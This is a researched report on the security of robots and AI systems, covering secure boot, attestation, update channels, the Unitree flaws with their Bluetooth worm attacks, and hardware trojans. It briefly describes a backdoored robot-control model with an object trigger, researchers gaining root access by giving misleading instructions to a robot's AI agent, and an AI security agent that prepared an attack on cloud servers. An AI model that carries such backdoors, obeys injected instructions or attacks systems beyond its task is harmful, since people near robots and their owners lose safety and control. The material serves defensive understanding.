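# Security of robots and advanced AI: hardware attacks, supply-chain back doors, stop codes and update channels

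## What must be trusted inside an autonomous machine

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each step. Examples include walking robots, self-driving cars, delivery drones and AI systems without a body that carry out tasks in a data center. The AI model that makes the decisions runs on chips, and its decisions reach any motors through other chips, wires and small programs that the owner never sees. Somebody who controls one of these parts may be able to disable the machine or take it over, even if the model picks the right actions. Most discussion of these machines' safety is about the model's decisions rather than these parts.

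*RFC 9334*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a choice that one party makes about a system, while trustworthiness is a quality of the system that may or may not justify that choice. An owner who switches on a robot chooses to trust every component at once, usually without knowing what most of them are.

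*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the components into four layers. The bottom layer consists of sensors, motors, power supply and low-level wiring. The second contains the operating system, the drivers and the middleware, which is software that carries messages between a robot's programs. The third contains the algorithms for perception, planning and control, including AI models. The top layer is outside the machine and consists of the servers that train models, collect data and send updates.

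### One command, from sensor to motor

The Berkeley Humanoid Lite is convenient for tracing a command through these layers because its designers published the hardware plans and code. It stands 0.8 m tall, weighs 16 kg and costs less than $5,000 in parts, according to *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a user tells it to walk forward at a certain speed.

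To stay upright, the robot has to track how its body tilts and turns. A motion sensor near the middle of the torso measures this, and a microcontroller (a very small computer on one chip) sends the readings to the main computer 250 times a second. The user trusts both the sensor chip and the microcontroller's firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware and stays in its memory when the power is off. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, reports that many devices rarely or never receive new firmware.

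The main computer is an ordinary mini PC with an Intel processor. Its user must trust the processor, the firmware that starts it and the operating system. The AI model, a small neural network, runs on the same PC. It computes a target position for each joint 25 times a second, using the body's rotation, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of the joints, the user's command and its own previous output.

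The model file, which holds the numbers that training produced, must be trusted at this step. An inspector cannot tell from those numbers what the network will do in every situation. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of attacks relevant to humanoid robots, describes an experiment in which researchers hid a function in the model controlling a robot arm. The arm worked normally until an everyday object came into view, then made movements the attacker had chosen. The object was the trigger, the signal or condition that activates a hidden function.

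The joint targets then travel over a CAN bus, a simple wired network also common in cars. The robot has four, one for each limb. The motors will follow whatever targets arrive, so the user trusts that nothing has altered them on the way. Feng and colleagues point out that a device spliced into such a line can change commands to a motor.

Each joint has its own driver board, which costs about $19. The board compares the target with the measured position and sets the current through the motor. The full parts list contains 22 actuators, so there are 22 of these boards, each running firmware. This firmware is the last software that can limit speed or force. An attacker who controls it can override the model's commands and remove the limits, after which collision avoidance in higher-level software no longer helps.

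The motor controller is also a natural place for a last-resort stop. *AGILOped* (2025) describes another open humanoid, in which a motor's internal controller stops the motor if it loses its connection for more than 100 milliseconds. Such a rule is meant to put the machine in a safe state, a condition in which it harms nobody when it stops or fails. This is difficult for a machine on two legs. A robot that loses power in mid-stride can fall on someone, and a brake that engages during a fast movement can make it drop its load.

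Unlike the Berkeley robot, most commercial robots have a company behind them that can change their software remotely. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree. The teardown found security flaws and a fairly typical set of layers: one main chip, Linux, middleware, and separate programs for balance, arms and speech. When the robot starts, the network and update programs launch before the ones that move the legs, and connections to outside servers stay open while it runs. The owner of a robot like this also trusts its update channel, meaning the servers, keys and connections through which a maker changes software in machines already sold.

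Other robots have more internal boundaries. The AgiBot X2 in *SSR* (2026) uses one computer for the AI model and another for motion control, and the two exchange data 1,000 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with three levels of control. A slow level interprets scenes and language, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and the lowest handles balance 1,000 times a second. The lowest level is a neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. This probably made the robot move better, but a safety-relevant job is now done by a model file instead of code that an engineer can read.

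An AI model in a data center depends on much the same things, except for motors. A request arrives over the network, a server passes it to the accelerator chips that run the model, and the answer goes back. The user has to trust the server's firmware and operating system, the accelerators and their firmware, the file of model weights and the network. The user also has to trust the operator, whose staff can replace any of these.

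### How each check rests on the one below

Makers have several ways to check that a component is genuine. The basic one is code signing, in which the maker uses a secret key to attach a cryptographic signature to a piece of software, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone alters even one line of a walking program on its way to the robot, the check fails. According to NIST (2018), a valid signature shows who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has modified it since. It does not show that the code is safe. If a thief steals the secret key, the robot cannot distinguish the thief's signatures from the maker's.

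Surve and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found that the handheld control unit of an industrial robot accepted unsigned firmware. The researchers installed a version that showed the operator false information about what the robot was doing, and the modified firmware remained after a restart.

Secure boot applies the signature test every time the machine starts, and runs only software that passes. For example, in NVIDIA's Jetson computers, one of which runs the AI model in the AgiBot X2, a program built permanently into the chip checks the bootloader, the program that will load the operating system. The check uses keys stored in fuses, which are memory cells that can be written only once. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the part of the process that relies directly on the fuses ends at the bootloader. The bootloader then has to check the kernel, the core of the operating system.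 The model weights usually load later still, so a robot can pass secure boot and then run a doctored model. Feng and colleagues stress that the weights need a check of their own.

The built-in program and its keys are the root of trust in this example, which means every other security check relies on them. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) says that roots of trust "must be secure by design", because the system trusts them inherently. The software above them forms a chain of trust, in which each layer guarantees that the next can be trusted.

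A software signature stays valid even after someone finds a mistake in the code. Suppose version 5 of a robot's software lets strangers log in, and version 6 fixes this. Version 5 still carries the maker's valid signature, so an attacker can reinstall it and log in. Rollback protection, which NVIDIA defines as preventing a system from going back from a later version to an earlier one, blocks this attack.

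Secure boot happens inside the machine, where an outsider cannot see the result. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which hardware and software it is running. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, the machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with reference values, and a third party uses the result to decide how to treat the machine. The machine builds this evidence in stages. Permanent code in the chip measures the bootloader before it starts, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. A valve in a chemical plant might accept commands only from a controller that has shown it is running approved software. A manufacturer can use the same method to protect an AI model, by releasing the decryption key only to a device that passes.

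The weak point of this arrangement is that each stage depends on the one below it. If a mistake in the permanent code lets an altered bootloader pass, that bootloader can load an altered kernel without checking its signature, and the kernel can then load any motor program. Rollback protection also fails if the attacker has replaced the software that enforces it. If the faulty code also takes the first measurement for attestation, the outside verifier may receive a clean report. The attacker can do all this without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key. The maker cannot repair the root of trust with an ordinary update, because its code was made permanent to keep attackers from rewriting it.

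Feng and colleagues note that a root of trust can check firmware but cannot establish that the chip itself is free of a hardware trojan, a malicious change made during design or manufacture. Surve and colleagues describe how a low-level fault can spread through a humanoid robot. Without a network break-in, an attacker overwrites firmware through a maintenance port, the robot's estimate of its own posture drifts, and its higher-level decisions go wrong. Control loops for walking often run in less than 10 milliseconds, so an alarm that takes a few seconds comes too late to prevent a fall.

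An attacker who controls the update channel can also compromise the machine. The update servers are in the top layer, far from the chip, but they can rewrite lower layers. An update from someone who holds the signing keys passes every test described above, because those tests check only whether the right key signed the software. Feng and colleagues therefore want emergency stops on robots to keep working when the main controller is compromised, and not to depend on ordinary software commands alone. They add that a stop function that works by software or radio can itself become a target.

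### Flaw, back door or kill switch

A flaw is a mistake in design or code that makes a system do something its makers did not intend. A back door is a way into a system that bypasses its normal access checks, whether someone put it there on purpose or left it through carelessness. A test password that an engineer forgot to remove is both a flaw and a back door. A stop code is a command from a machine's owner, its maker or an authority that halts or disables the machine. The mechanism that carries out the command is commonly called a kill switch, especially when it works from a distance.

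A delivery robot might have a function that cuts power to its motors when a certain message arrives over the mobile network. The same code could be a kill switch, a back door or a flaw, depending on who can send the message and whether buyers have been told. If the manual describes the function and only the owner can send the message, most people would call it a kill switch and probably want one. If only the maker can send it and has never told the buyers, they will call it a back door when they find out. If the robot obeys the message from anyone because nobody added a check on the sender, it is a flaw.

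The maker of a robot may regard its stop function as a safety measure against theft, while a foreign government whose postal service bought a thousand of the robots may regard it as a threat. Documenting the function settles part of this dispute, because the function is then no longer secret, but it does not settle who should hold the key. A maker who can replace a robot's software can also send an update that leaves the robot motionless, even if it has no stop function.

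### Who could attack, and by which route

Surve and colleagues list 39 kinds of attack, but as of 2025 they knew of no major public case against a humanoid robot. Many of the attacks they list come from experiments on factory arms, drones and cars. Applying them to humanoids is an inference, though a reasonable one where the parts are the same. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can already access.

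- A thief, or anyone else with physical access, can open the casing and look for a debug port, a connector that engineers use for testing and repair. If the maker left it unlocked, it may allow the attacker to read secrets from memory or replace firmware. Robots are more exposed to this than servers, because they work in hospitals, shops and streets where strangers can walk up to them.
- A remote intruder needs a network service with a flaw or without a password. One survey that Surve and colleagues cite found more than 100 systems running ROS, a widely used robot middleware, open to control by anyone on the internet.
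- An insider at the maker can insert code while the company is building an update, or copy the signing keys. Uptane, an update system for vehicles, is an attempt to limit the damage from stolen keys. An insider at a data center may be able to swap model weights or server firmware directly.
- A supplier can alter a chip, a circuit board, a software package or a pretrained model before the maker receives it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of robots that run on large AI models, keep two of these cases apart: a model file with a back door inside it, and a robot software package that someone has tampered with. A signature from the maker protects against neither if the maker signs the finished product without noticing.
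- The maker needs no break-in at all. It chose the root of trust, it holds the keys and it runs the update channel, so a change of ownership or of policy at the company can turn a service into a means of control.
- A state can employ intruders or recruit insiders, and so use any of these routes. It can also pass a law or issue an order that compels a maker, a supplier or a data-center operator under its jurisdiction to send a stop code or an altered update, and it may forbid the company to tell the machine's owner.

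## Unitree's walking robots: security flaws found in 2025 and 2026

Several of these routes have turned up in the products of Unitree, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou that Wang Xingxing founded in 2016. Unitree began with four-legged "robot dogs" and later added humanoids. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) calls the G1 the company's flagship humanoid. A G1 weighs about 41 kg and costs around $20,000. Laboratories and universities buy it, and BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that China's army has deployed Unitree robots.

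At these prices, independent researchers can afford to buy a robot and take it apart. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026), Olivier Laflamme, who found several of the flaws below, recounts how he and a fellow researcher bought a Unitree dog with their own money and spent seven days attacking it. Unitree probably has so many published flaws partly because more people have examined its robots.

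### An undocumented tunnel in the Go1

The Go1 is a robot dog that Unitree marketed to researchers, teachers and hobbyists. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that its operating system contained a remote-access program. According to ZME Science, the program connected the dog to CloudSail, a service from the Chinese firm Zhexi Technology. The robot opens this connection, called a tunnel, from inside the owner's network, so an ordinary firewall lets it through and a person at the other end can send the robot commands.

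That person needed a key for the service. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894*, an entry in the flaw list of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes the tunnel as a back door that gave complete remote control to the manufacturer and anyone else with the key. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) An advisory with the same title, *CVE-2025-2894*, adds that the tunnel exposed the network around the dog. A stranger could therefore have used a Go1 in a university laboratory to reach the laboratory's other computers. Unitree's documentation did not mention the function, and owners could not accept or refuse it.

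Owners did not know that anyone with a certain key could reach their robots without permission, so their protection depended on everyone who held it. Unitree invalidated the key two days after the report, but this did not remove the program from robots already sold, and whoever runs the service could presumably issue a new key.

### UniPwn and the shared Bluetooth key

To set up a new Unitree robot, its owner uses a phone to send it the name and password of their Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed an attack, which they called UniPwn, that a stranger nearby could use during this step to take full control of the robot. It worked on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's report *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

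The robot accepted any correctly encrypted setup message as coming from the owner's phone. But all G1s and several other models used the same key, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could send valid messages to all the others. Once somebody had published the key, an attacker did not need to own a Unitree robot.

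The other mistake was that the robot passed the network details to its operating system without checking them for anything else, so it would also run a command hidden among them. The command ran as "root", the account with full administrator rights. The flaw affected both dogs and humanoids because Unitree builds them from related software. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), all the company's models use firmware that descends from MIT Cheetah, the code of a research robot.

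According to Red Hot Cyber, Makris pointed out that an attacker with root access could also stop the owner from installing new firmware, which would leave the robot permanently vulnerable. The owner might see a message that the update had failed and not know why.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. They say the company stopped answering in July, so they published their findings. In a public statement on 29 September, which PC Gamer quotes, Unitree thanked users for their help in finding vulnerabilities and promised updates "in the near future". Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics told reporters that Unitree had ignored earlier disclosures and repeated attempts to make contact.

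### Alias Robotics' study of the G1

Mayoral-Vilches also found much to praise in a teardown of the G1 published the same month, and rated the robot's defenses B+. In a companion paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) call the security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

Unitree protects internal files of the G1 with its own two-layer encryption scheme. One layer uses a fixed key that is identical across the fleet, and the researchers removed this layer. The other depends on the hardware of the individual robot. The researchers did not break it completely, but they describe the number sequence behind it as predictable.

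Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that every 300 seconds the robot sent readings from several kinds of sensor, together with the state of its internal services, to two outside servers without notifying the operator. They argue that this violates Articles 6 and 13 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which require a legal basis for handling personal data and an explanation to the people concerned. They call the robot a "covert surveillance node". Unitree said in its September statement that it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorization.

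Both descriptions could be partly right. Many makers collect regular status reports to find faults, and a battery reading is less private than a recording of a conversation. Which description fits better depends on what the messages contained and whether owners had agreed to them in the app's terms. The lack of notice is a problem either way, because owners who do not know about the connection cannot block it.

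The same researchers ran an AI security agent on the G1 itself. The agent surveyed its surroundings and prepared an attack on Unitree's cloud servers, but the experiment did not go beyond preparation. This shows that a hijacked robot is also a computer on somebody's network, one that has cameras and can move. The paper also recommends defenses built on this kind of agent. Alias Robotics develops such agents, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation.

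### More findings, from December 2025 to February 2026

In December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao told a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, that they had found flaws in almost every channel Unitree robots use to communicate. The congress program lists Bluetooth, two other radio and video links, and the cloud. A flaw in a cloud management service let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. They also gained root access by giving misleading instructions to the AI agent that talks to users.

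In February 2026 Laflamme published two flaws in the Go2 robot dog. In one, the robot accepted small programs from the local network without requiring a login. In the other, it trusted a list of preset movements stored in the owner's phone app, which an attacker could alter. The researchers tied their hidden code to a button on the handheld controller, and the button still triggered the code after a restart.

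INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), from the same month, explains that Unitree encrypted its firmware updates with key material that an outsider could obtain. An outsider could therefore alter an update, and the robot would accept it. The flaw appeared to affect all of the company's products at the time, although nobody had publicly shown how to get an altered file into the update process. Updates also need a signature to show who issued them, because encryption alone does not.

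### Laflamme's two flaws in the G1

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and published his results on 27 August 2026. His report is titled *UniBLEed*, as Novel Bits notes in *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026). It describes two separate ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. Both affect firmware up to release 1.5.2 on the G1 EDU, a version that Unitree lists as a separate model.

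An attacker on the same network as the robot can exploit the simpler flaw, CVE-2026-76639. A chatbot service on the G1 accepts files meant to extend its knowledge, but it did not properly check where it stored them. Another service would run whatever was in a certain folder without checking it. Neither service verified who sent a request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) also mentions that every program on the robot could read a secret key that should have been available to very few.

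An attack using CVE-2026-76640 starts within Bluetooth range of the robot. Unitree had tried to secure Bluetooth setup by giving each robot its own key. A nearby phone could request the key, but only in an encrypted form that Unitree's cloud service alone could decrypt, so it should have been useless to a stranger.

However, the cloud service opened it for anyone with a free Unitree account. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the service checked whether the account was valid but not whether the robot belonged to that account.

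With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup functions, which had another input fault. The program reserved a fixed amount of memory for incoming data and did not check whether the data would fit, so extra data could overwrite neighboring memory and change what the program did next. Programmers have known about this kind of fault, called a buffer overflow, for decades.

Laflamme, quoted in Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), says an intruder could watch and listen through the robot, replace its AI models, or tamper with its movement. The intruder could also switch off collision detection and other safety checks on a machine that weighs as much as a 12-year-old child. These checks evidently ran where someone who broke in through the Wi-Fi setup could disable them.

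Paganini writes that the attack reached any G1 within Bluetooth range, but VulnCheck's advisory for the Bluetooth flaw, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, lists only the G1 EDU. The Hacker News could not confirm that other Unitree robots were affected.

Unitree's response was much better than in 2025. Laflamme found the cloud fault in May, and the company added the ownership check between 1 July and 6 August, before he published. It also paid him $5,000, later raised to $6,700, and he described the collaboration as close to ideal. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), on 1 September Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme has not tested the update.

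The same kind of mistake keeps recurring, though. In October 2026, more than a year after UniPwn, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another flaw in the Go2 that lets an attacker insert commands through unchecked input. The flaw has a severity of 9.4 out of 10, and OffSeq knew of no attacks that used it.

### How one robot could infect another

Both UniPwn and Laflamme's Bluetooth attack are "wormable", meaning a hijacked robot can attack others without further human help. The robot's Bluetooth radio normally waits for a connection from the owner's phone, but it can also search for other devices. A program with root access can use the radio to find another Unitree robot and exploit the same fault there, and that robot can then spread the attack in the same way.

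In the UniPwn attack, each robot already held the key to its neighbors, because they all used the same one. Laflamme's attack relied on Unitree's cloud service to unlock the key of each new robot, so the ownership check blocked the exact sequence he had demonstrated, even on robots that still ran the old firmware. An owner's account can still recover the key of the owner's own G1, as The Hacker News points out. A thief who stole the account of a company with 20 robots could presumably unlock all 20.

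Laflamme's test, on two robots in one room, showed that one G1 can infect another, but it gives little evidence of what would happen in a building with 50 of them. Such an infection grows only if each hijacked robot infects more than one other on average. That number depends on how many vulnerable robots come within Bluetooth range, how often the attack fails, and how quickly owners notice. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* also stresses that the spread of UniPwn would depend on settings, updates and operators' habits.

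For an owner with a single robot at home, the chain would usually end at once. It could continue in a warehouse or a robotics department, or at a trade fair, where robots from many owners stand next to each other and then travel home. There has been at least one public demonstration besides Laflamme's. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a conference in Shanghai in late 2025 where a security team hijacked a G1. The robot hit a mannequin on the head, and the attack spread to other robots nearby.

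### Carelessness or intent

After UniPwn, Makris asked whether Unitree was introducing such vulnerabilities "on purpose" or through "sloppy development". He and Finisterre had also left this question open in their report on the Go1. The word "backdoor" in the official entry covers both cases, so it does not settle the question.

The Bluetooth flaws look like carelessness. Unitree can already change its robots' software through updates, so it would gain little from deliberately adding a flaw that works only at close range and that any stranger can use. Competitors and makers of other devices have made similar mistakes. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without a login, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. INCIBE's advisory reported no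 fix.

The Go1 tunnel is harder to explain as an oversight. Somebody at Unitree or a supplier almost certainly put it there deliberately, because it required installing a remote-access program, opening an account with the service behind it and connecting a product line to it. Its purpose is still unclear. It may have been a convenient tool for customer support that nobody removed or documented. The fast cancellation of the key fits this explanation, but a company caught hiding a back door would also have reason to cancel the key quickly. The G1's data reports raise a similar question about purpose, because someone wrote the code that sends them.

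Several kinds of evidence could decide the matter:

- The history of the source code would show who added the tunnel, when, and in response to what request.
- CloudSail's connection logs would show which robots somebody had contacted. Sessions that follow customers' complaints would point to support work, while visits to robots in foreign laboratories whose owners had never asked for help would be hard to excuse.
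- A comparison of robots sold in China with exported ones would show whether foreign buyers received different software.
- A long recording of the G1's decrypted messages, set beside the terms that owners accept in the app, would test Unitree's statement about private data.

Researchers can do the last two themselves with robots they buy. Only Unitree and Zhexi can supply the first two, and they would have to let an outsider verify that the records are complete.

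In 2026 Unitree paid a researcher and fixed the flaws he found, which is some evidence that its robots' flaws came from carelessness rather than intent. But it is weak evidence about the Go1, which came earlier. Even if the flaws were accidental, that should only partly reassure a government that buys robots, because the maker still controls the updates. The US later banned new foreign-made robots.

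### Why Unitree could fix the cloud sooner

Unitree added the ownership check to a program on its own servers, so it protected every G1 at once, including robots that were switched off or whose owners had never heard of the flaw. The cancellation of the Go1 key worked in the same way and took two days.

Each robot runs its own copy of the firmware, so to repair the Bluetooth faults Unitree had to write a new version, test it on a machine that can fall over, and deliver it to each robot. Requiring pairing (in which two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret and remember each other) probably also affects the phone app, which has to work with both old and new firmware. Unitree released the new firmware on 1 September, a month or two after the cloud fix. A robot that has been switched off since August is still vulnerable when somebody turns it on.

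Other products also differ in whether owners have to install the fix. A researcher found that a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the maker corrected this on its servers by 20 July 2026 and that owners did not have to install anything. Element Digital's *Brake Check* (2026) describes a trailer-brake controller that any phone in Bluetooth range could operate. New firmware for the two current models took seven weeks, and each owner has to open the app and start the update. An older model has no fix yet.

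This may help explain a statistic in the same article by Modern Robotics & A.I. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the hacker conference DEF CON, collected 255 records of flaws specific to robots. It confirmed fixes for 127 of them, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the remaining flaws may have undocumented fixes, so the true gap could be smaller.

A single flaw in a cloud service can expose every robot the service protects. The fault that Qu and colleagues presented in December 2025 gave access to every G1 on the internet, which no Bluetooth flaw could do. Checks on a server are quick to repair, which is a good reason to keep some there, but they should not be the robot's only defense.

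### Remedies that follow from the faults

UniPwn would have been far less serious if each robot had had its own key. The maker can create a random key for each robot in the factory and store it in a chip that does not release it to ordinary programs. An attacker who takes one robot apart then learns only that robot's key. This costs more than a shared key, because the maker has to run a system that assigns keys and replace them after a repair. Individual keys are also difficult to add to robots that customers already own.

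Laflamme's attack shows that separate keys are not enough if one service will unlock them all. The service has to check, for every request, that the account owns the robot. When an owner such as a university sells a used G1, the old account should lose access and the robot should get a new key. A correct check does not stop an attacker who has stolen an account, so a maker might reasonably limit how many keys an account can request in a day and alert the owner to each request.

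Pairing that requires physical presence would address the Bluetooth faults more directly. For instance, the robot could accept a new phone only for a minute after somebody presses a button on its body, or the owner could type in a code printed inside the battery compartment. Another robot across the room can't press the button or read the code, so an infection could not spread by this route as long as the robot rejects every other setup message before pairing. This method is less convenient for a warehouse with hundreds of robots. A button also offers little protection in a hotel lobby, where a visitor can press it, so a code under a locked cover would be better there.

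Even with these measures, the software must handle input carefully, because a phone with the right key can still send malformed data. UniPwn, both of Laflamme's G1 flaws and the Go2 flaw of October 2026 all involve unchecked input. Programmers can remove much of the danger by treating all input as data, never as a command, and by using programming languages that prevent writing past the end of a buffer. A setup service also doesn't need root rights. If it ran with few privileges, an intruder who broke into it would still have to get past another barrier.

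The most important way to protect people near the robot is to separate the software that connects to the network from the functions that keep the motors safe. A small, separate controller could enforce limits on speed and force, and accept only a narrow set of messages from the main computer, such as target positions. It would have no radio and would reject any request to raise the limits unless someone was physically at the robot. An attacker who gained root access through Bluetooth could still make the robot walk in the wrong direction, but not strike with full power.

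Two computers alone do not guarantee this, because the second may carry out every command the first sends. Collision detection that relies on cameras and AI models needs a powerful computer, so it will probably stay on the networked side, and only simpler protections such as force limits and contact sensors can move to the small controller. That controller will also have faults. If the maker can update it remotely, an attacker who controls the update channel can reach it, and if a technician has to visit every robot, some faults will stay for years.

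## Changes hidden in chips and parts during manufacture

A separate safety controller protects the people near a robot only if its chips do what their designers intended. Secure boot and code signing cannot confirm this, because they check only software. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published its concern about the military's reliance on chips made abroad. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) dates the first published hardware trojans, which are malicious changes hidden in a chip's circuitry, to around 2008. Most public knowledge of these trojans comes from examples that researchers built.

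### Who can alter a chip, and when

Most companies that design chips do not make them, because a modern chip factory, or foundry, is too expensive. They send a foundry a layout file containing the shape and position of every transistor and wire. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), describes eight stages in a chip's life, from the first concept to the end of sales, and concludes that an attacker can insert a trojan circuit in three of them.

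- During design, engineers turn an idea into a detailed circuit with the help of software tools. A dishonest engineer can add a function that nobody asked for, and so can somebody who has tampered with the tools.
- During integration, the company combines its own work with finished blocks from other firms, since it would be wasteful to design everything from scratch. A block may contain more than its seller advertises.
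- During manufacturing, the foundry turns the layout file into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to build the chip layer by layer. An attacker can change the file on its way to the foundry, or change the masks inside it.

A dishonest test house can also let altered chips through, and the firm that loads secret keys into finished chips can copy those keys. Someone who obtains a finished chip can induce faults in it without a trojan.

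Rekhi and colleagues also rank the attackers on a threat scale from 0 to 10. The scale gives only an order, so a 10 does not mean twice the threat of a 5. Dishonest people working together in all three stages score 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. The researchers consider designers more dangerous than manufacturers because a designer knows which internal states almost never occur and can use one as a trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuits into a finished layout, where they are easier to find.

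Attackers can also tamper with circuit boards and sensors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *SenTrojan* that an assembler can add a small component to a sensor's circuit, and a repair technician can do the same after the sale.

### Trigger and effect

A hardware trojan usually has two parts, a trigger and an effect, called the payload. Becker and colleagues describe an early trojan by King and others, in which a processor gave an outsider complete control after receiving a certain network message. Other trojans leak a secret key, falsify a measurement or stop the chip.

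The trigger keeps the trojan's effect hidden during testing. Suppose a trojan reacts to one particular 64-bit number. There are 2<sup>64</sup> such numbers, or about 18 billion billion. A tester who tries a billion random numbers per second would take about 585 years on average to find the right one. Trying the numbers in order avoids repeats and cuts the average to about 292 years.

A tester with 1,000 copies of the chip could cut the random search to about seven months. But the attacker can use a 128-bit number as the trigger, and then even a billion copies would not help. The trigger might also be a sequence of events or a date, and the tester does not know which of the chip's many inputs to examine. Factory tests are designed to find manufacturing defects, which are not deliberately concealed, so they are a poor guide to whether a chip contains a trojan.

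### Trojans made from existing transistors

In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip without adding circuits. Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. If the foundry uses the wrong type of dopant in parts of a few transistors, a logic gate can get stuck on one output. The wires and outlines stay the same, so ordinary microscope images of these layers look normal.

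They applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers to create secret keys. The generator keeps 256 bits of changing internal data and encrypts part of it to produce each 128-bit number. The attacker can fix most of the internal bits at known values and choose how many stay unpredictable. If 32 do, there are about 4.3 billion possible outputs, which an ordinary computer can go through in minutes.

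The altered generator passed its built-in self-test, and its output passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness. The NIST tests check for patterns in the numbers, and the encryption step removes visible patterns even when an attacker can predict its input. The trojan has no trigger and is always active, but it goes unnoticed because its output still looks random.

In 2016 Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan presented A2, a trojan with an analog trigger. Earlier triggers that waited for repeated events counted them with digital circuits, which take up space. Wang and colleagues explain that A2 replaces the counter with a capacitor, a component that stores charge. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches and slowly loses it again, so only an unusually rapid series of switches fills it. When it fills, the trojan changes a stored bit that controls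 a program's privileges. Yang and colleagues built a real processor containing A2, and the ordinary programs they ran on it did not trigger the trojan. *T-TER* (2019) proposes defending against A2 by arranging a chip's wires so that tampering leaves evidence.

### Comparing real chips with their plans

If a foundry, or someone handling the design on its way there, has changed a chip, the chip no longer matches its layout file. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues, some of them from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, tested whether an inspector can find such differences. They presented the work in May 2023, and Ruhr University Bochum describes it in *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

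Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them made at a foundry. Their smallest structures measured 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, spanning four generations of technology. The team could not put trojans into finished chips, so Moos changed the design files. His colleagues then had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing where they were.

The researchers exposed the lowest layers with chemicals and mechanical grinding, and photographed them with an electron microscope. The picture of the 65-nanometer chip alone consists of 4,225 images. Software then compared the plans with more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. It found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, where one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also wrongly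 flagged 500 unchanged cells, about one in 3,000, which is few enough for people to check by eye.

This is a good result, but the method can only find changes made after the design was finished. If a dishonest designer has put a trojan into the layout file, the chip will match the file and the method will miss the trojan.

The Bochum team hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would catch the remaining changes. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to test whether this was realistic. Small vertical connections in each cell appear in the images as bright dots. The researchers averaged the dots' positions over 50 copies of each type of cell, which removed most of the noise, and then compared cells of the same width with different functions.

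Five pairs of cells had identical dot patterns at 28 nanometers, as did one pair at 40 nanometers and one at 90. At 65 nanometers, the closest pair was not quite identical. Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. A sharper microscope would not help much with these, because the cells have the same layout of connections.

Dorschel and colleagues used the look-alikes to put a trojan into the design of Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping two cells was enough at 28 nanometers, and swapping three was enough at 65. The processor then treated every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers tested the altered processor in simulation and did not manufacture it. One person with access to the files could make such a change, which weakens the argument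 by Rekhi and colleagues that a manufacturer has to add circuits. However, this trojan has no trigger, so simply testing whether an ordinary program can reach protected memory would expose it. A hidden trigger would require many more swaps, so the designer still has an advantage.

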